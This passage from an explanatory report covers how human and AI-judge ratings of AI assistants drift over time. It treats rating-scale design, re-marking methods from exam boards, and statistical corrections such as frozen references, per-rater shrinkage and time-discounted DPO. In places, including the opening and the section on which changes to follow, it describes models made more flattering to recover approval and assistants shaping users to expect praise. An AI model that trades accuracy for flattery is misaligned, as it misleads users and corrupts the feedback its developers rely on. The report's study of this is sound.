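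The company might then search for a fault that doesn't exist, which would waste time but do little other harm. A worse response would be to train the next version harder on user approval. If that version is more flattering but no more accurate, approval may still recover, and it would look as if the old model had a fault that the company had fixed. Once users got used to the new tone, approval would fall again, and the company might repeat the process.

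In the small model with α = 0.5, keeping approval at 0.5 raises the reference point by 0.25 each period, so quality must also rise by 0.25 each period, indefinitely. If accuracy can't improve that quickly, the developer may be tempted to make up the difference with warmth and praise.

No company is publicly known to have gone through this whole cycle, so it remains a conjecture. The closest evidence is of how one company responded to disappointing numbers. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

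This is evidence of commercial pressure to make a model more appealing, but it doesn't show a company misreading drift, because GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o. Some users may have found it especially cold because they were used to GPT-4o's warmth, though no published test separates that effect from the change in the model.

OpenAI responded more carefully to complaints about its coding assistant, Codex. Around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, in September 2025, a growing number of users reported that Codex was performing worse. The team saw no immediate sign of this in its own use or its main product metrics, but assigned engineers to investigate full-time for a week. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the engineers found no single large cause for a steady decline.

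The Codex team found several smaller faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. Codex also became less accurate when it had to summarise a long conversation repeatedly, and a growing share of sessions involved such summaries. A bug that sometimes made the model switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People were also connecting Codex to more external tools, and it performed better with simpler setups in the team's tests.

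The engineers fixed faults and advised users to keep conversations short and focused. Rising expectations may explain some of the remaining complaints, but Tibo describes no check in which people rated old answers again. If the team had assumed that users had become pickier, it would have missed the faults.

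## Collecting ratings that keep their meaning

Some kinds of drift are easier to prevent, or at least measure, while people are still rating. A developer can then change the wording of the scale, the page layout, who sees the ratings, and what people rate. After a year of thumbs-up clicks, the developer can't find out whether people were being polite, tired or hard to please.

### Words in place of stars

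On the online labour market where average ratings climbed for nine years, five stars had come to mean little more than "fine". In *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, Garg and Johari (2019) tested whether more specific answer choices could undo this. For 90 days in the summer of 2018, the site added an optional private question to the form clients fill in after a job. It randomly assigned clients to one of six versions of the question, and the analysis covers nearly 59,000 clients. Each verbal scale had two negative choices, one neutral and three positive, so clients could praise good work without using the top choice. The table shows the four main versions.

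| Type of scale | Lowest and highest choices | Average (0 to 5) | Change per earlier rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's expectations | "Much worse than I expected" to "beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 | +0.008 |
| Adjectives | "Terrible" to "best possible freelancer!" | 3.65 | −0.004 |
| Others the client has hired | "Worst freelancer I've hired" to "best freelancer I've hired" | 3.76 | +0.009 |
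| Numbers | 0 to 5 | 4.59 | +0.001 |

Clients gave the top score 80.6% of the time on the numerical scale, but no more than 35.8% of the time on any verbal one. The adjectives and the numbers came with the same question, so the gap of almost a full point comes from the answer choices alone. Garg and Johari's explanation is that people dislike feeling dishonest, and that calling a mediocre worker the best you have ever hired feels like a lie in a way that giving five stars doesn't when everyone does it.

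Top verbal ratings also predicted rehiring better than top numerical ones. Clients who chose "best freelancer I've hired" rehired that person at 1.56 times the average rate, compared with 1.18 times for clients who gave 5 out of 5.

Average scores on the new question did not visibly rise over the 90 days. When the same site launched its star ratings in 2007, the average rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 in three months. But the typical client in the trial gave only about three ratings, so the flat average is weak evidence of what happens when someone uses a scale all the time.

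The last column of the table is a better guide to drift. On the expectations scale and the comparison with other hires, scores rose slightly with each rating a client had already given. In a version of the comparison scale that told clients their answer wouldn't affect the freelancer's score, the increase was 0.014 points per earlier rating. At these rates, a client's scores would be 0.8 to 1.4 points higher after 100 ratings. Few clients gave that many, and those who did may have found better workers. Ratings that used adjectives showed no clear change.

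Paid annotators can easily give 100 ratings in a couple of days. They have less reason than employers to be kind, but if ratings inflate as raters gain practice rather than as time passes, a new scale could lose its advantage within a week.

Two of the verbal scales have another drawback for AI. They counter leniency by tying the rating to the reference point, which is itself a source of drift. If an assistant improves steadily and its users' expectations keep pace, they could go on choosing "about what I expected" for years, and the developer would see no improvement. Asking users to compare an answer with others they have seen causes the same problem. Choices that describe what the user could do with the answer, such as "I could send this as it is" or "I had to correct a fact", should depend less on expectations, though that is a guess until someone tests them over many months.

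A mostly positive scale is not always best. Garg and Johari also had about 500 online workers rate the English in ten short essays that experts had scored. Several of the essays were bad, but a scale from "fair" to "phenomenal" had no word for bad. That scale would have needed more than twice as many ratings as the best of the five scales to rank the essays equally well.

### Keeping the page the same

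Small changes to the rating page can move ratings as much as a year of drift. When the site showed the comparison choices in random order, the average rating fell from 3.76 to 3.46. Clients picked whichever choice came first 25% of the time, and each of the others 14% to 17%. A fixed order keeps this bias constant, but reversing the order halfway through the year will create a jump that looks like a change of opinion.

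The time at which rating buttons become available also affects how people rate. Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems*, studied Piki, a music app whose users must rate each clip before hearing the next. Some users earn small payments for their ratings, as annotators do, and some had been pressing "like" for every song. In February 2021 the app began to unlock its buttons one at a time: "dislike" after 3 seconds, "like" after 6 and "super-like" after 12. Users became pickier, and their average scores differed less from one user to another.

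That second effect could reduce drift from changes in who rates. If raters have similar averages, replacing half of them changes the overall average less. It would not eliminate the drift, because even with the delays, a user's other ratings predicted their rating of a song better than other people's ratings of that song did.

The before-and-after comparison had no control group, but a later randomized trial confirmed that timing changes ratings. In the trial, "like" unlocked after 3, 6 or 9 seconds for different users. Longer waits led to fewer likes and more super-likes, probably because users who have already waited nine seconds don't mind waiting three more. A delay therefore changes what each button means, so developers who add a delay shouldn't compare ratings from before and after the change. Garg and Johari suggest keeping the old question on the form alongside the new one until the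 old data are no longer useful.

### Asking for a choice and a verdict

On Chatbot Arena, people who voted "both are bad" couldn't also say which answer was less bad, so the site lost comparisons as voters became harsher. Chen and colleagues recommend always asking both which answer is better and whether the answers are acceptable.

Suppose 100 people judge two saved answers, A and B, in January, and 66 prefer A, 80 accept A and 60 accept B. In June, 66 still prefer A, but only 70 accept it and 50 accept B. People have become stricter, or better at spotting faults, without changing which answer they like more. If instead only 50 preferred A in June and acceptance of B hadn't changed, the developer should look for something specific to A, such as a tone people have grown tired of.

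Asking raters which answer is better and whether either is good enough lets the developer record shifts in their standards separately from the ranking, though it doesn't prevent those shifts. The developer needs both questions because a comparison alone can't show whether either answer is acceptable. Asking both adds time to every task, and some people who have just rejected both answers may not think hard about which is better. Asking them to choose the better answer first would probably help.

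### Privacy and delayed ratings

Hiding a rating from the person rated addresses leniency, which is a different problem. Clients on the marketplace were more candid in private ratings than in public ones until the site began using the private ratings in workers' scores. In Garg and Johari's trial, telling clients that their answer wouldn't count towards the score made almost no difference (3.78 against 3.76), perhaps because they already assumed a new question didn't count.

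When people rate AI, keeping the ratings private should help most where a low rating could hurt a person, as in a support chat where an employee may have written the replies. Someone attached to a companion character could rate it on a page separate from the conversation, but the developer can't honestly promise that the rating won't change the character.

Delayed ratings help when people's ability to judge an answer at first sight is changing. If users get better at noticing invented references, immediate approval of answers that contain them will fall over the years. Approval two days later should fall less, because many people who missed the flaw at first will have found it by then. Delayed ratings don't protect against rising expectations or changes in how people use the scale.

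Delayed ratings are expensive to collect. Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid each participant $40 to $100 for two weeks, and got second ratings for only 71 of 182 conversations. Their email-triggered system worked only with Gmail in the Chrome browser and missed conversations on phones. The conversations that people rate twice are therefore not a typical sample, and if the makeup of that sample changes, the delayed ratings will drift too.

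### Written criteria and examples

Annotators' standards are less likely to shift when they share written criteria. The criteria might define "acceptable" as "answers every part of the question and contains no factual error" and include sample answers that barely pass and barely fail. This should limit both rescaling and the effect of replacing one annotator with another.

People can still come to interpret the same instructions differently. After a year of better assistants, an annotator may decide that "every part of the question" includes things the user only hinted at. In research on marking school essays, Quellmalz (1980) called this "scale instability" in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, meaning that raters apply the same criteria differently in different sessions. She used "rater drift" for raters moving away from the criteria during a single session.

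The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of schoolchildren, tries to prevent its scoring guide from being interpreted differently over time in two ways. Scorers must qualify by marking responses from earlier years. Staff also record how they applied the guide to any new type of response, so that trainers years later can make the same decision.

Such methods seem to keep drift small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that over successive rounds of a large test, marking became slightly harsher for short English answers, stayed stable in mathematics, and became harsher in some cases and more lenient in others for essays. Overall, the drift changed pupils' results by less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. The company's business is marking tests,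 so it has an interest in this result. School questions also have clearer right answers than requests for advice, and children's writing doesn't improve every few months as AI responses do.

### Re-marking old exam scripts

Examination boards have to check for drift whenever they reuse a question that a person must mark. If this year's pupils score higher than those of eight years ago, they may have learned more, or the markers may have become more generous. NAEP has current scorers re-mark a pool of responses from the earlier test, then compares the new scores with the old ones. Because the responses are the same, any shift in the average comes from the scoring.

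In 2020, scorers for NAEP, which is run by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), re-marked 1,000 responses from 2012 to each of three reading questions for nine-year-olds. They gave exactly the same score as before 77%, 93% and 83% of the time, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. Agreement can be higher on questions with a definite answer. The TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items* gives an international average of 97% for ten-year-olds' mathematics.

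Two people marking in the same week also disagree, so imperfect agreement across years isn't by itself evidence of drift. NCES therefore expects agreement across years to be about as high as agreement between two scorers in the earlier year. It accepts 60% agreement on a complex writing task with a six-point scale. Judging a chatbot's tone is probably more like scoring that task than marking arithmetic.

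To detect a shift in one direction, NCES's *t statistics* divides the average change in score by its standard error:

t = average of (new score − old score) / (standard deviation of those differences / √N).

Suppose 830 of 1,000 responses get the same score as before, 100 score a point lower and 70 a point higher. The average change is −0.03, the standard error is 0.013, and t is −2.3. If 90 had gone down and 80 up, agreement would still be 83%, but t would be only −0.8. Scoring stops when t is below −1.5 or above 1.5, and supervisors discuss examples with the scorers or retrain them. With large samples, this rule stops about 15% of questions whose scoring hasn't changed, so a developer who applied it monthly would get nearly two false alarms a year.

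Choosing which old answers to re-test can also produce a false result. Suppose raters' standards have not changed, and they accepted 80% of all answers last year and accept 80% today. Verdicts on borderline answers are partly luck, so today's raters might accept 90% of the answers that passed last year and 40% of those that failed. A developer who re-tests equal numbers of each will see acceptance rise from 50% to 65% and wrongly conclude that raters have become more lenient. A developer who re-tests only the answers that passed will see acceptance fall from 100% to 90% and wrongly conclude that raters have become stricter.

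Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, examined how such choices affect the statistics. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, ran simulations with 50 to 1,000 re-marked responses. The usual test gave far too many false alarms unless the re-marked responses had the same mix of scores as the full set. The other solution is to have two people mark each response on the first occasion and compare the new scores with the second person's. Tests that did this gave false alarms only about 2% of the time.

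An AI annotation vendor can check for drift by slipping saved answers into the normal queue, as exam boards do with old scripts. But boards also use responses with known scores to check individual markers. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes retraining or dismissing markers who disagree with the experts too often. A vendor shouldn't use the same answers to measure drift and to screen annotators. If it removes everyone who departs from last year's verdicts, the remaining annotators will agree with those verdicts on the test answers, and the check will show no drift even if their standards for everything else are changing.

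AI developers also need to check for drift more often than once every eight years. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination*, which followed examiners in a national English test from 2002 to 2014, found that individual examiners' strictness changed over time. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* found that estimates of each examiner's strictness in a US medical licensing test could become much less useful within months.

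### A monthly schedule of repeated answers

Suppose a developer wants to notice a fall in acceptance from 83% to 81% between one month and the next. That starting level and rate of change are close to those for unchanged models on Chatbot Arena. The usual convention is to allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and require an 80% chance of catching a real change. Then

ratings needed each month = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.83 × 0.17 + 0.81 × 0.19) / 0.02² ≈ 5,800.

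On the bell curve, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. A team of 300 annotators could supply slightly more than this as follows.

1. Save 600 prompts with their answers, drawn at random from ordinary use. Leave out any whose correct answer may change, such as questions about prices or current laws.
2. In the first month, collect ten new ratings of every saved answer. Use these as the baseline, and ignore any ratings the answers had before.
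3. Each month, give every annotator 20 of the saved answers, unmarked and at random points among 400 ordinary tasks. This produces 6,000 ratings, or ten for each saved answer.
4. Choose 18 of the 20 from answers the annotator has never seen. From the seventh month, make the other two answers that the same annotator rated six months earlier.

Placing the saved answers at random keeps them from all coming at the end of a shift, when tired annotators may judge differently. At a minute each, the 6,000 ratings take 100 hours a month, or 5% of the annotators' work.

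The formula treats the two months' ratings as unrelated, so it overstates the number needed when raters judge the same answers in both months. If D is the share of answers on which the old and new verdicts disagree, the developer needs about 7.84 × D / 0.02² ratings a month. The disagreement rates on the three NAEP questions, 7%, 17% and 23%, would give about 1,400, 3,300 and 4,500 ratings a month. The developer can measure D in the first month from the ten ratings of each answer.

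Waiting longer reduces the number of ratings needed by far more. The table shows how many it takes to detect a steady fall of two points a month by fitting a straight line, again assuming that ratings are unrelated.

| Months of data | Ratings each month | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,800 | 11,600 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 4 | 620 | 2,500 |
| 6 | 190 | 1,100 |

A longer series is also more reliable. Acceptance on Arena sometimes jumped by several points within days, and collecting more ratings doesn't average out a jump that affects everyone. If such influences typically move each month's acceptance up or down by one point, the difference between two months has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, however many ratings the developer collects, so a two-point fall wouldn't stand out. Over six months, the same influences add an error of only about 0.24 points a month to the slope.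 Unless a developer has to react within weeks, collecting about 200 ratings a month for half a year is the better plan.

Staff turnover makes changes in satisfaction harder to measure. Ratings from one person tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.05, 20 ratings from each of 300 people give only as much information as about 3,100 independent ratings. If the vendor replaced the whole team between two months, the smallest change the developer could reliably detect would grow from 2 points to about 2.7. Even a clear fall might only mean that the new team was stricter.

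The two answers that each annotator sees again deal with this. They give 600 pairs of verdicts a month from the same people, or 300 if half the team has left. A fall of two points a month adds up to 12 points over six months, and about 180 pairs are enough to detect that, even if people change their verdict on a third of the answers.

### Raters who recognize an answer

An annotator who remembers an answer may repeat their earlier rating, which hides drift, or may suspect a test and take more care than usual. In this schedule, each annotator rates about 2,400 other items between the two occasions, so most will probably have forgotten the answer. The schedule also allows a check for memory effects. If acceptance falls only for answers an annotator hasn't rated before, memory is a likely reason.

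Annotators may also recognize an answer as old without remembering it, because its phrasing is typical of an earlier model. Some of the resulting harshness in their ratings is a real change in taste, and some may be prejudice against anything that looks dated. Rewriting the saved answers would remove this clue, but they would no longer be the old model's answers.

A developer can reserve some of the 600 places for answers with a known mistake. If acceptance falls only for these answers, annotators have probably become better at spotting errors. An equal fall for sound answers suggests that annotators are applying a higher standard. Each group is smaller than the whole set, so this comparison needs more months of data.

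None of this works inside a user's own conversation, because people expect an assistant to answer the question they have just asked. To track ordinary users, Chen and colleagues suggest panels that rate the same answers at intervals. They also propose an experiment in which some people use stronger AI and others use weaker AI on matched tasks. Everyone then rates the same saved pairs of answers, with a later follow-up. This would directly test whether using better AI makes people stricter, and how long any effect lasts.

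## Adjusting for drift and deciding which changes to keep

Developers can't reword the scale for ratings they have already collected, but they can correct for some of the drift if the records include dates, rater identifiers or votes on models that never changed. The main options are to subtract the drift seen on unchanged models, adjust each rater's scores, or give older judgements less weight. These corrections can shift the same ratings in opposite directions, so developers also have to decide whether the corrected ratings should reflect the earlier standard or the current one.

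### Subtracting the drift of unchanged models

Chen and colleagues tested a simple correction on votes from Chatbot Arena. If voters become harsher towards all unchanged models at about the same rate, votes on some of them show how much to subtract from votes on the others. The researchers took 18 unchanged models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months, and did the following for each one:

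1. Set aside every pair that includes the model.
2. Use the remaining pairs of unchanged models to estimate how far the rate of "both are bad" votes had moved in each month, comparing each pair only with itself.
3. Subtract that month's movement from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.
4. Measure any trend that is left.

The correction cut the average monthly rise in the 18 models' rejection rates from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19, removing about 86% of the drift. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a significant downward trend.

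The table shows a small made-up example in which the developer wants to know whether models A and B have got worse. Every cell has the same number of votes.

| Pair | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D (reference) | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| E and F (reference) | 22% | 25% | 29% |
| Average change in the references | – | +3 | +6 |
| A and B, as recorded | 14% | 18% | 20% |
| A and B, corrected | 14% | 15% | 14% |

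The recorded figures rise by 1.5 points a month, which looks like a fault in A or B. The corrected figures show no trend.

Plain subtraction works badly for models that voters rarely reject. If rejections of a much stronger pair had risen from 3% to 5%, subtracting 6 points would leave −1%. Correcting in log-odds is safer. The log-odds of rejection rose by about 0.42 on average for the two reference pairs, and subtracting that from the log-odds of the stronger pair's May figure turns 5% into about 3.3%.

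The correction removes anything that affects all the models alike. If users began asking harder questions, every model's rejection rate would rise, and the correction would subtract that rise along with any effect of changing standards. This is useful for comparing models, but it means the amount subtracted may reflect more than how picky people have become. Using saved answers to fixed prompts as references would rule out changes in the questions as a cause.

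References also have to stay in use. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that many models leave Chatbot Arena and their scores stop updating, while the questions people ask keep changing. In its simulation, rankings became unreliable when models retired under these conditions. A developer who needs to replace a reference should therefore have people rate the old and new ones side by side for a while. Errors still build up over repeated replacements. If each replacement adds an independent error of one point, four add a total error of about two points.

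A few votes on familiar systems can also help update a reward model. *TuneJury* (2026) describes a model that predicts which of two pieces of AI-generated music people will prefer. To adapt it to votes cast after its training data ended, the researchers fitted corrections to its scores while holding a familiar music system's correction at zero. Fitting the corrections to 30 new comparisons raised the model's agreement with voters by about 3 points, and using 100 raised it by about 5. Retraining the model on 250 comparisons helped less than fitting the corrections to 30.

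Even with all 598 available comparisons from February and March, the corrected model matched only 64% of April's votes, compared with 72% on a test closer to its training data. April's votes were also harder to predict, and listeners rejected both pieces in 25% of them. Some of the gain from the correction came from adjusting to unfamiliar music systems, so the gain doesn't measure how much listeners' standards had changed.

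### Checking what moved before correcting it

Many companies now have an AI model score their product's answers, and this AI judge can drift too, for example when its provider replaces it with a new version. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell whether the judge or the product has changed. The developer saves a set of answers with human scores, called frozen references, and regularly slips one into the judge's queue. Changes to the product can't affect these saved answers, so if the judge starts scoring them differently, the judge has changed.

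Li's test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and, after each saved answer, multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (usual gap − current gap)

where the gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ is the size of the bet. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. A second series bets that the judge has become more lenient, so the overall risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often anyone checks.

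Suppose λ is 2 and the judge's scores drop by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rescaled gap drops by 0.05, so each saved answer multiplies the stake by about 1.1, and the stake passes 40 after 39 answers. Random variation in the scores would slow this.

When the judge changed from one version of Google's Gemini to another, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which also made the product look worse, the method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs. The usual approach is to repeat an ordinary significance test as each new score arrives, and it raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. A developer who keeps checking human ratings for drift faces the same problem.

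The judge has to rate the saved answers often enough for the developer to detect a change in the judge before acting on the false decline. Li's rule therefore allows a delay after an alarm about the product. In the test with the stricter prompt, that alarm counted as a change in the judge if the saved answers also raised an alarm within the next 300 items.

The same test can be applied to a human panel, with this month's raters in place of the judge. But the test treats the original human scores as permanently correct, so an AI judge that still matches scores from 2024 will pass even if users now want something different.

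### Correcting each rater's scale

A single monthly correction treats all raters alike, although some score everything 20 points lower than others. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, corrects for such differences after training a reward model on everyone's judgements. For each rater, the method fits a straight line:

rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset.

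The offset captures how generous the rater is, and the slope captures how widely they spread their scores. A line based on a few ratings is unreliable, so PEBS pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² measures how much raters really differ from one another and V measures the uncertainty about this rater.

Suppose the average offset is 60 and one rater's scores suggest an offset of 40. Real offsets vary with a standard deviation of 10, so τ² is 100, and single scores scatter around a rater's line with a standard deviation of 20. After four ratings, V is 400 / 4 = 100, the weight is 0.5 and the estimate is 50. After 16 ratings, V is 25, the weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 44.

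Raj tested the method on 1,394 people in PRISM, who had scored AI replies from 0 to 100. With one line for everyone, the typical error in predicting a person's score was 25.5 points. A separate line for each person reduced the error to 23.7 points, and PEBS reduced it to 23.3, an improvement of 8.58% over the single line. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, which is most of that improvement.

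PEBS needs at least five ratings per person to beat the single line, and with about three it does worse. Separate lines without shrinkage need about 20 to match the single line. PEBS also made predictions worse for 28.1% of people. Raj recommends checking for harm to minorities, because the method pulls people with unusual scales and few ratings most strongly towards everyone else. On a dataset of ordered choices rather than numerical scores, the gain was only 0.47%.

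The correction doesn't change which of two answers the model predicts a given rater will prefer, because an upward-sloping line keeps answers in the same order, so the share of preferences predicted correctly stayed at 68.3%. The correction matters more when a developer combines scores from different people. Suppose a rater with an offset of 40 gives one answer 62, and a rater with an offset of 60 gives another 70. The second answer has the higher raw score. But if the raters' slopes are equal, the first answer ranks higher after correction, because it is 22 points above its rater's offset and the second is only 10 above.

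PEBS assumes that each rater's use of the scale doesn't change. When Raj fitted it to people's earlier ratings and used it to predict their later ones, the gain was still 7.55%, so scales were fairly stable for as long as people took part. Over longer periods the assumption could fail badly. If a rater's offset falls from 60 to 50 halfway through 200 ratings, PEBS will estimate it at about 55, which is too low for the first half and too high for the second. Because there are so many ratings, PEBS will give that estimate a weight close to 1.

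Research on exam marking offers a way to model how a marker's strictness changes over time. In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, Uto (2022) notes that earlier models estimated strictness separately for each period. This wastes information, because a marker's strictness in one month is usually close to what it was the month before. Uto's model links the estimates for neighbouring periods.

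The same idea would work with offsets. Suppose a rater's offset was reliably 60 last month and typically moves by 3 points a month, and 16 new ratings suggest that it is now 50. The formula for ω, with 3² = 9 in place of τ² and V at 25, gives the new evidence a weight of 0.26. The estimate therefore moves only to 57.4, because most of the drop is attributed to luck. If next month's ratings also suggest 50, drift becomes probable, and the estimate moves to about 54.5.

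Adding time doesn't remove the need for references, since the scores alone still can't separate stricter raters from worse answers.

### Giving old judgements less weight

A developer who mainly wants to know what people prefer now could simply rely less on old data. Son and colleagues built this into direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version, non-stationary DPO, uses their time-dependent Bradley–Terry formula and tries to learn the present reward. It minimises

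Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × (penalty for a comparison made at time t)

where T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a comparison's weight halves about every 13.5 time steps, and the entire history counts for as much as 20 steps at full weight.

A lower γ forgets an old standard sooner but leaves less data to learn from. The researchers' theory suggests setting

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

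where B limits how much preferences could have changed in total and d is the number of features that describe an answer. A developer therefore needs some idea of the drift before choosing γ. Forgetting also has a price. For a given amount of drift, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences are stable.

In one experiment, the researchers spread 10,000 comparisons at random over 100 time steps. One existing reward model chose the winners before a switching point, and another chose them afterwards. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 on these comparisons and tested whether it agreed with the later choices. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, ordinary DPO learned the old preferences, and the new method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate. When the two reward models disagreed on 70%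 of comparisons or fewer, or when nothing changed, the methods were about equally accurate.

Another experiment moved survey answers gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-stationary DPO reached more than 60% accuracy, while methods that ignored time stayed around 55%. Writing the time step into the prompt hardly helped, perhaps because the training data didn't include the time step used in the test.

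These tests treat the newest preferences as correct, so they show that discounting can find a new standard but not that a developer should adopt it. In the experiments that switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, the researchers also calculated γ from the true switching point. Their formula gives about 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. In practice, a developer wouldn't know when the switch happened, although in a simpler simulation any γ from 0.5 to 0.9 led to similar final accuracy.

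Discounting by age also gives less weight to old judgements that still hold. If only people's taste in poems has changed, last year's comparisons of code are still as useful as new ones. *PEARL* (2026) tries to forget selectively by reacting to prediction errors. When its simulations reversed some preferences, the method's uncertainty estimate jumped, then fell as predictions recovered. A model that stopped learning kept predicting high rewards no matter how many preferences had changed.

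Some behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime, shouldn't follow recent ratings at all. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of ways to keep updating language models, describes training objectives that fit current preferences but add a penalty for moving away from earlier, approved behaviour. To set that penalty, developers have to decide how much of the old standard to keep.

### Old standard or new

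Suppose people accept 85% of one kind of answer in the first year and 64.5% in the second, although its quality hasn't changed. Each year has the same number of ratings.

| Treatment | First year | Second year | Combined acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85% | 64.5% | 74.8% |
| First-year ratings get a tenth of the weight | 85% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| References restore the first-year standard | 85% | 85% | 85% |
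| References bring old ratings up to date | 64.5% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Discounting older ratings moves the result towards the newest standard. Frozen references usually move it back to an old standard, because developers tend to measure drift from the first month. But developers can also use the measured drift to convert old ratings to today's standard without discarding any, as the last row shows.

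That is sometimes the only way to reach the new standard. In the earlier example, two equally good writing styles were each rated in a different year. Giving first-year ratings less weight doesn't help there, because the older style's acceptance rate is still 85% however little each rating counts. References that people rated in both years would show that the gap came from a change in standards.

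Discounting older comparisons is more useful when the ranking changes. If 73% of people preferred a warm answer to an accurate one last year and only 27% do now, a monthly correction applied equally to all answers can't capture the reversal. Giving last year's comparisons a tenth of the weight of this year's brings the combined figure to 31%, close to the current 27%.

### Which changes to follow

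One reason to follow a changed standard is that the assistant will serve people with today's needs. Someone who now relies on it for work may reasonably reject an answer that was good enough when they were only curious. Users also become better judges, as when someone who once accepted a legal summary with invented cases learns to check for them. Restoring the old standard would teach the assistant that invented cases are acceptable. Son and colleagues treat present preferences as the most important for their method, and Chen and colleagues say a measure of current satisfaction should reflect any real growth in users' needs.

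The case for a fixed standard is that people can become harsher or milder for reasons unrelated to what helps them. Someone used to good explanations may rate an explanation of a tax form lower than they once did, though it is just as useful to them. A tired annotator may rate answers differently at the end of a shift even though the quality of the answers hasn't changed. The assistant may also have influenced the standard. If a flattering assistant teaches its users to expect praise, the newest ratings come from the people it has influenced most, and discounting older ratings would give those newest ratings the most weight.

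The disagreement is largely about what causes ratings to change, so neither policy can be right for every change. The table lists ways a developer might handle several of these changes.

| What changed | Evidence for it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raters notice errors they used to miss | Acceptance falls mainly for answers with known errors | Follow the new standard and re-rate old acceptances |
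| Users need more from an answer | People describe tasks that the old answer can't do | Follow the new standard |
| Users are used to better answers | People who use stronger assistants become harsher than similar people who don't | Follow it to predict satisfaction, remove it to compare quality |
| Raters are tired | Verdicts change during a shift and recover after rest | Remove the change |
| The assistant has changed what users like | People given one version come to prefer its style more than people given another | Don't train on the change until users have had a chance to reconsider it |

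The third case is hard to recognise because researchers can't separate fading pleasure from a change in the scale, even with the retrospective corrections they apply to well-being scores. The last case is the hardest in practice because developers influence their users' tastes with every release and have a commercial interest in calling the result a preference.

### Moral judgements that changed within two weeks

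Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, show how hard it is to tell why people's judgements change, even when the same people judge repeatedly. They asked participants which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check.

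On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart tended to agree less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Instability made people harder to predict. The researchers compared 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable with 147 people for whom both were relatively stable. Models trained separately on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. In three of four tests, models trained on a single session also made more errors for that group the further ahead they had to predict.

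The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that chance alone will make people less consistent on pairs they find difficult, a pattern Keswani and colleagues cite as part of their evidence that the changed answers weren't just noise. Under the formula, a person who values one patient 2 units above the other chooses the less favoured patient 12% of the time, rising to 38% if the gap is only 0.5. The growing disagreement between sessions is better evidence of real change, though it is modest and covers only a fortnight.

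The stable group and some others came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI should follow their later choices. Or they may have been tired and ignored facts they still cared about, in which case the earlier choices are the better guide. The choices look the same either way, and a method that favours recent data would follow the later ones in both cases. The researchers therefore recommend asking people for their reasons and showing some of them where their answers conflict.

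Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing whether a judgement reflects a preference before deciding how to use it. Developers would repeat some items later, reword others and change the order of the answers. They would then exclude or give less weight to responses that don't reflect a stable opinion, and repair questions that people misunderstand. The repeat test could wrongly penalise raters who have learned something, since their answers also change. It would be fairer to ask whether the new answer lasts, stays the same when the question is reworded and matches what the person does. A rater who starts rejecting invented citations, keeps doing so and checks citations in their own work has probably changed their standard for a good reason.

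### Reporting a fixed-standard and a current measure

Chen and colleagues recommend that rating platforms report both a current measure, which is the ordinary acceptance rate, and a fixed-standard measure, which estimates what that rate would have been if people had judged as they did in a chosen base period.

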